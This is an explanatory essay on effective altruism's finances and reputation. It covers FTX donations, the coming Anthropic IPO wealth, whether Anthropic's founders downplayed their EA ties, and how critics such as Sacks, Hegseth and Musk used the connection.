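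Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive for a researcher who had spent a year's grant on rent while doing the research, but much weaker for an organisation that still had the money. ARC made a similar distinction, saying the question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and had poorer prospects of raising more.

Repaying money already spent can also shift the loss onto other donors, who never agreed to compensate FTX's customers. Effective Ventures said it had avoided this by using only money from FTX or from donors who supported the settlement.

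### Should they have refused it beforehand?

Kahn reported the view that EA should have avoided anyone whose fortune came mainly from crypto, because the industry was speculative, lightly regulated and prone to financial crime. The movement had already had a warning in October 2020, when the US government charged Ben Delo, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX who had donated to EA causes, with failing to maintain proper checks against money laundering. He later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $10 million fine. Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said MacAskill stopped mentioning Delo as an important donor but went on promoting Bankman-Fried.

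Crypto fortunes can also vanish quickly. The Future Fund had planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, but it closed after nine months with many promised grants unpaid. Recipients who had hired staff or started projects because they expected the money suffered even if they had never spent any stolen funds.

Accepting the money also helped Bankman-Fried. One FTX advertisement showed his photograph beside a line about making "the biggest global impact for good", a claim that was easier to believe when respected charities took his grants. A good reputation helps an exchange attract deposits, so even honest recipients may have contributed to the fraud in this way.

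A charity does not need to prove fraud before it turns down a gift. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, applied for a grant and was offered one, but its trustees rejected the money after due diligence and other checks. The usual defence of those who accepted is that professional investors examined FTX and missed the fraud too, but EA's leaders had testimony from people who had worked with Bankman-Fried and left, which most investors did not.

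A gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, helps separate the objection to crypto from the objection to fraud. In 2021 he gave Shiba Inu tokens to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him the tokens without being asked. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million, roughly four times the total the Future Fund awarded.

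Buterin had not taken the tokens from customers, so nobody had a claim to get them back. Their price was extremely unstable, but a charity can deal with that by selling quickly and spending only what it has received. Critics of crypto could still object that the value came from speculators, some of whom were bound to lose money, but those speculators had chosen that risk, unlike FTX's depositors. The main lesson of FTX is to check where a donor's money comes from and not to rely on future gifts. A ban on crypto donations would have kept out Buterin's gift as well as Bankman-Fried's, and would not stop a dishonest donor from another industry.

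### Is Anthropic's wealth a safer source?

AI is likely to be EA's next large source of money. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* summarises an August 2026 *Financial Times* report that AI fortunes had revived the movement. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees had signed the Giving What We Can Pledge. Donations reported for Giving What We Can rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to about $2 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, Sjir Hoeijmakers, acknowledged "a hit from FTX" and a fall in enthusiasm, but said the organisation had "more than recovered". These figures are poor evidence of what the public thinks of EA, because a few newly rich donors can raise them.

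Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KQED gives, the company's 5% would be worth about $75 billion, about 470 times what the Future Fund awarded. Gizmodo cites an estimate that donations linked to Anthropic could add $15 billion a year to American giving, a 2.5% increase.

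Only some of this money will go to EA causes, but charities are already competing for it. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that philanthropies are talking to employees of AI companies who expect to sell shares. Because many AI researchers have ties to EA, some of the money may reach causes that most donors overlook, such as wild animal welfare.

Money from Anthropic's shareholders has a much better origin than Bankman-Fried's. Anthropic sells a real product, and its shares now trade on a public market. But charities that rely on this money would still depend on a single company. If the share price fell sharply, many could lose income at the same time, as the Future Fund's recipients did in 2022.

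Conflicts of interest are a greater danger for AI safety groups than for other charities. Some of these groups test AI models, criticise the companies that make them or lobby for laws to restrain them. If their donors' wealth is in Anthropic shares, a report or law that hurts the company could also shrink the group's funding. This creates pressure even if nobody gives an order. One forum commenter thought the same pressure had kept people quiet about Bankman-Fried, since "everyone's salaries depended on them not knowing". The concern extends beyond EA. When Anthropic funded 1,000 coaches to help non-profits, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) warned in its headline that "the fox can't guard the henhouse".

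Supporters of taking the money can reply that it will come from many people. The Future Fund depended on one man's businesses, but Anthropic's seven founders and dozens of its employees can each choose different causes. Donors can also sell their shares before giving, or give several years' funding at once, so that a charity's budget no longer depends on the share price. Refusing the money would leave a funding gap, because few other donors care enough about AI risk to replace it.

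Selling the shares protects a charity from a crash, but does less to reduce its reluctance to offend people who might give again. Having many donors doesn't fully solve that problem either if most of them work for the same company. A group that investigates Anthropic has good reason to refuse money from the company's founders and staff, or at least to limit how much of its budget comes from them and publish the amount. A charity that distributes malaria nets can accept their money far more easily, because its work doesn't involve judging Anthropic.

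## Has Anthropic been candid about its ties to effective altruism?

Anthropic's founders do not call themselves effective altruists, although the company's wealth could soon pay for much of the work of effective altruism (EA). Dario Amodei told a *New York Times* podcast in 2023 that he did not consider himself one, but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", as Shultz (2026) recounts in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, admitted much less in a *WIRED* profile of the company in March 2025, and people in the movement accused her of misleading readers. Anthropic's opponents have also used the connection against it, usually in disputes about other issues.

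### The *WIRED* quotations

When *WIRED* asked Daniela Amodei about EA, she replied, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." She said she did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Her colleague Amanda Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything". The reporter noted alongside these answers that Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky and that Askell was formerly married to William MacAskill.

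On 30 March 2025 a post on the movement's online forum called it dishonest to suggest that Anthropic and EA had no strong ties. The writer said the two women had given a false impression of the company, when they could simply have said that EA principles motivated many people there. The writer did not mind the founders rejecting the EA label and did not want Anthropic to present itself as an EA organisation.

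### Were the statements true?

Daniela Amodei's remark in *WIRED* that she was "not the expert" on effective altruism is true in a narrow sense. Her husband knows far more about it than she does, and one commenter pointed out that being married to an expert does not make someone an expert. But she knew the subject well, and a reader unaware of this would have taken her for an outsider. The couple's 2017 wedding website said they were "both excited about effective altruism" and defined it briefly and accurately. She has also said on a podcast that her brother was a fan of GiveWell as early as 2007 or 2008.

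Some commenters thought it unkind to use a wedding website against her. Others replied that she runs a very powerful company and that her views on EA are of public interest. The website seems to be fair evidence because the couple published it openly and it bears directly on what she told a journalist.

Nobody can disprove her statement that she does not identify with the term. People leave movements, and EA changed a great deal between 2017 and 2025. The website shows that she was once enthusiastic, but she may have lost interest since.

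Her claim that the term was outdated is the hardest to defend. The Centre for Effective Altruism still used it, and the centre's chief executive, Zach Robinson, sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust at the time. She may have meant that the term had gone out of fashion among people she knew, which would not be surprising after FTX. It has not disappeared since, and *The Economist* ran a cover story on EA in October 2026.

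Askell's statement is harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as a "theme". Anthropic sells software to businesses and does not describe itself as an EA company. But all three people then on the Trust had links to EA institutions. The first of the company's stated values was to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which is close to how many effective altruists describe their goal. Anthropic had also hired someone to lead research on "model welfare", or whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally, a question few people outside EA were discussing.

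In the forum discussion, an Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave a better description of the company, calling it "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but far less so than an actual EA organisation. Askell's answer conveyed only the second point. But she was not hiding her own history, since her personal website still mentioned her membership of Giving What We Can.

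### Were there good reasons to keep a distance?

The same employee agreed that the quotations were misleading when read alone and would not have said them. But the employee thought a journalist can make almost anyone look bad by searching their public statements for the most damning lines. That might explain why Askell's comment lacked a qualification she would have given in a longer conversation. It explains "outdated" less well, because that word is hard to make accurate by adding context.

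Another commenter defended the quotations, arguing that the article as a whole gave readers a fair picture, including the marriages and the early investors' links to EA. The post's writer replied that the reporter had supplied those facts. This reply seems right, since an article can be informative even when the people interviewed for it are evasive.

A stronger defence came from a forum contributor who compared Anthropic with FTX. Bankman-Fried had talked about EA constantly and used it to promote his exchange, which privately upset several people in the movement. By the time the fraud came to light, his promotion had tied EA's reputation to his own. The contributor wrote that Anthropic was keeping as far from EA as it "semi-honestly" could, and that this was probably safer for both, because Anthropic avoided a label with a bad reputation and EA would suffer less if Anthropic ever had a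 scandal.

The post's writer accepted all of this but still objected to the quotations, arguing that Anthropic could distance itself from EA by acknowledging some overlap and saying that EA did not guide the company. In the writer's view, implicitly denying the history made the speaker look shifty and made EA look toxic. Dario Amodei had managed to make this distinction in 2023, when he declined the label but admitted his sympathy, whereas his sister declined it and also played down how much she knew about EA.

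FTX was probably one reason for her caution, but not the only one. A commenter who knew the industry wrote that many people in AI disliked EA because of Bankman-Fried and because they blamed it, wrongly in the commenter's view, for the OpenAI board's brief removal of Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. EA has had other image problems since, and AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism. The post's writer suspected that Anthropic had made a communications decision to distance itself from EA, but the evidence was two short interviews.

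Several people in the discussion said the quotations had reduced their trust in Anthropic, since leaders who were evasive about facts anyone could look up might also be evasive about safety problems outsiders could not see. One commenter was unmoved and said that executives of a company worth $61.5 billion, as Anthropic then was, almost always talk this way. That makes the quotations less shocking, but it does little to reassure people who hoped Anthropic would be more open than other companies, which is part of how it presents itself.

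### What the founders have said since

In a later magazine profile, Daniela Amodei gave an answer that fits the record much better. She compared herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without belonging to a party. Forum users noticed that this was warmer than the *WIRED* quotation. Some thought it was still reputation management, and one suspected that she couldn't repeat the earlier answer because it had been ridiculed.

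Her brother declined to be interviewed for a *New York Times* profile published on 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026) ("The surreal life so far of Claude's founder"), a Chinese summary of the profile, repeats his earlier position that he is not an effective altruist but agrees with some of the movement's ideas. The profile linked him to EA anyway. A university friend recalled him seriously discussing how many chickens' lives were worth one human life. The conversation was in the early 2000s, before the movement had a name, so it shows that he already thought this way, not that he had joined a movement.

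The *Times* also traced his involvement with EA to 2008 and reported that other future co-founders were strongly interested in it when they lived together in San Francisco. Shultz, who writes the newsletter *Hard Reset*, concluded from this and the wedding website that the Amodei siblings "are full of it" when they distance themselves from the movement. He also noted that Anthropic encourages new employees to commit some of their shares to charity. The history supports Shultz's complaint about Daniela Amodei's 2025 answer. The charitable giving is weaker evidence, since many wealthy people give to charity without being effective altruists, and neither point shows that Dario Amodei's more careful answer was false.

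### How opponents have used the connection

Anthropic's best-known critics have invoked EA more often than FTX.

| Critic | Date | Did the criticism invoke EA or FTX? | Underlying dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI and crypto | October 2025 | Neither | Whether Anthropic was using safety fears to win favourable regulation |
| David Sacks | November 2025 | EA and Bankman-Fried | Why Americans distrust AI, and how strictly to regulate it |
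| Pete Hegseth, US Secretary of War | 27 February 2026 | EA only | Limits on the military's use of Claude |
| Elon Musk, founder of the rival AI company xAI | About 1 March 2026 | FTX and Bankman-Fried | Anthropic's public image, amid commercial rivalry |

In an October 2025 post on X, David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit one's own business, for example by supporting requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

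In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) disagreed. Drawing on his experience of judging corporate claims, the Semafor technology editor concluded that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really did differ about the nature of AI. He also included a criticism from the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincerely worried but thought this made the company hypocritical, because its work on AI made it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. Being sincere about the danger also doesn't prove that the founders were candid about EA. If anything, it makes their *WIRED* answers stranger, since they were playing down their connection to a movement that shared one of their main concerns.

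Dario Amodei replied to the criticism of Anthropic's policies on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million. In response to the accusation about regulation, Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. He also denied that Claude was unusually biased politically, citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

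The statement does not mention EA, FTX or Bankman-Fried. It did not need to in order to answer Sacks's October accusation, which was about regulation. But it left the company's history with EA unexplained, and Sacks brought EA into the argument a few weeks later.

Sacks wrote in November that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he described a $1 billion plot by a network of EA billionaires, with Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz among its funders. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors.

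The donors are real, and three of them, Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had also invested in Anthropic. But Bankman-Fried probably gave only a small share of the total. His Future Fund awarded $160 million across all its causes, and Weiss-Blatt named Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. Bankman-Fried had also been unable to fund anything since 2022. Naming him made the network sound disreputable but explained little about how it worked three years later.

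Sacks's evidence that the money had changed public opinion was thin. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides how much EA donors spend there. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Sacks aimed this attack mainly at campaign groups and their funders, and the article includes no response from Anthropic.

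Pete Hegseth made the most damaging attack, though he did not mention FTX. On 27 February 2026 he wrote on X that Anthropic had tried to coerce the US military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and he mocked the company's "defective altruism". In the same post he ordered his department to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

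*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Neither limit depends on EA. Many civil liberties campaigners oppose mass surveillance, and forum users observed that Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because the technology was not yet reliable enough. Hegseth used EA to suggest that Anthropic was imposing a private ideology on the armed forces.

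Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands the day before Hegseth's post, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". In Truthdig's *When AI Goes to War*, he describes the disagreement as one about the two restrictions. He was responding to the Pentagon's terms, since Hegseth had not yet made his remarks about EA. Many consumers seem to have sided with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract on the day of Hegseth's post. The next day, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate, and Claude overtook it in Apple's App Store for the first time.

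Effective altruists had mixed reactions to Hegseth's post. One forum user said they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another warned that EA already had a serious image problem with about half of American politics and that celebrating the conflict would make it worse.

A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

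Two days after Hegseth's post, Elon Musk agreed with a widely shared thread on X that compared Anthropic to FTX. Lukas, the technology commentator who wrote the thread, said that the company had "FTX energy" and that Dario Amodei gave off "Sam Bankman-Fried vibes", according to U.Today's *Musk Believes Anthropic Has SBF Vibes* (2026). He praised Anthropic's models but found its corporate image unsettling, according to TokenPost's *Elon Musk Suggests Anthropic Has “FTX Energy” Amid AI Rivalry*. Guavy's *Musk Compares Anthropic to FTX* adds that the thread pointed to both companies' roots in EA and their wholesome branding, though this summary is AI-written and so less reliable.

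Having an image like Bankman-Fried's is poor evidence that Anthropic has behaved like him. His crime was taking customers' deposits, and Musk's comments and the thread, as reported, include no similar accusation against Anthropic. The comparison also overlooks that Bankman-Fried advertised his connection to EA, while Anthropic's leaders have drawn criticism for playing theirs down. Still, the comparison is a reasonable warning that a company's talk of doing good should not replace checks on what it does.

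Musk had been attacking Anthropic for months on other grounds. In February, when the company raised $30 billion, he wrote that its AI "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men", and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. The Miami Herald reports that he also accused the company of stealing training data on a massive scale.

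Musk's hostility did not last. By May he had agreed to sell Anthropic computing power, a deal that also let him hurt his rival Sam Altman, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) reports that in July he wrote, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic", and called it the leader in AI. He was conceding Anthropic's success, which has no bearing on whether its founders resemble Bankman-Fried. Still, he agreed to do business with the company two months after endorsing that comparison, which suggests that he did not take the comparison very seriously.

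Political attacks continued that autumn, with more emphasis on Amodei's views about AI risk. In September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that allies of President Trump were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", the belief that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Trump's allies could do this without bringing up EA or FTX, because Amodei himself has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

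### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic describes some of these disputes as business risks. It warns that its conflict with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. Nolan lists Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out to her.

Readers disagreed about how frank the document was. Nolan thought its warnings might be the wildest that any company had published before a share sale. She noted that Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk even "within our organization". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety closely, thought the company was playing the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he argued that it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Daniela Amodei's answer to *WIRED* had similarly made Anthropic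 sound more conventional. Nolan was comparing the warnings with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing them with what many people in AI safety believe.

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a group of people with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", without mentioning effective altruism. Most of the trustees with links to the movement had left by then, so the omission misled investors much less than it would have in March 2025.
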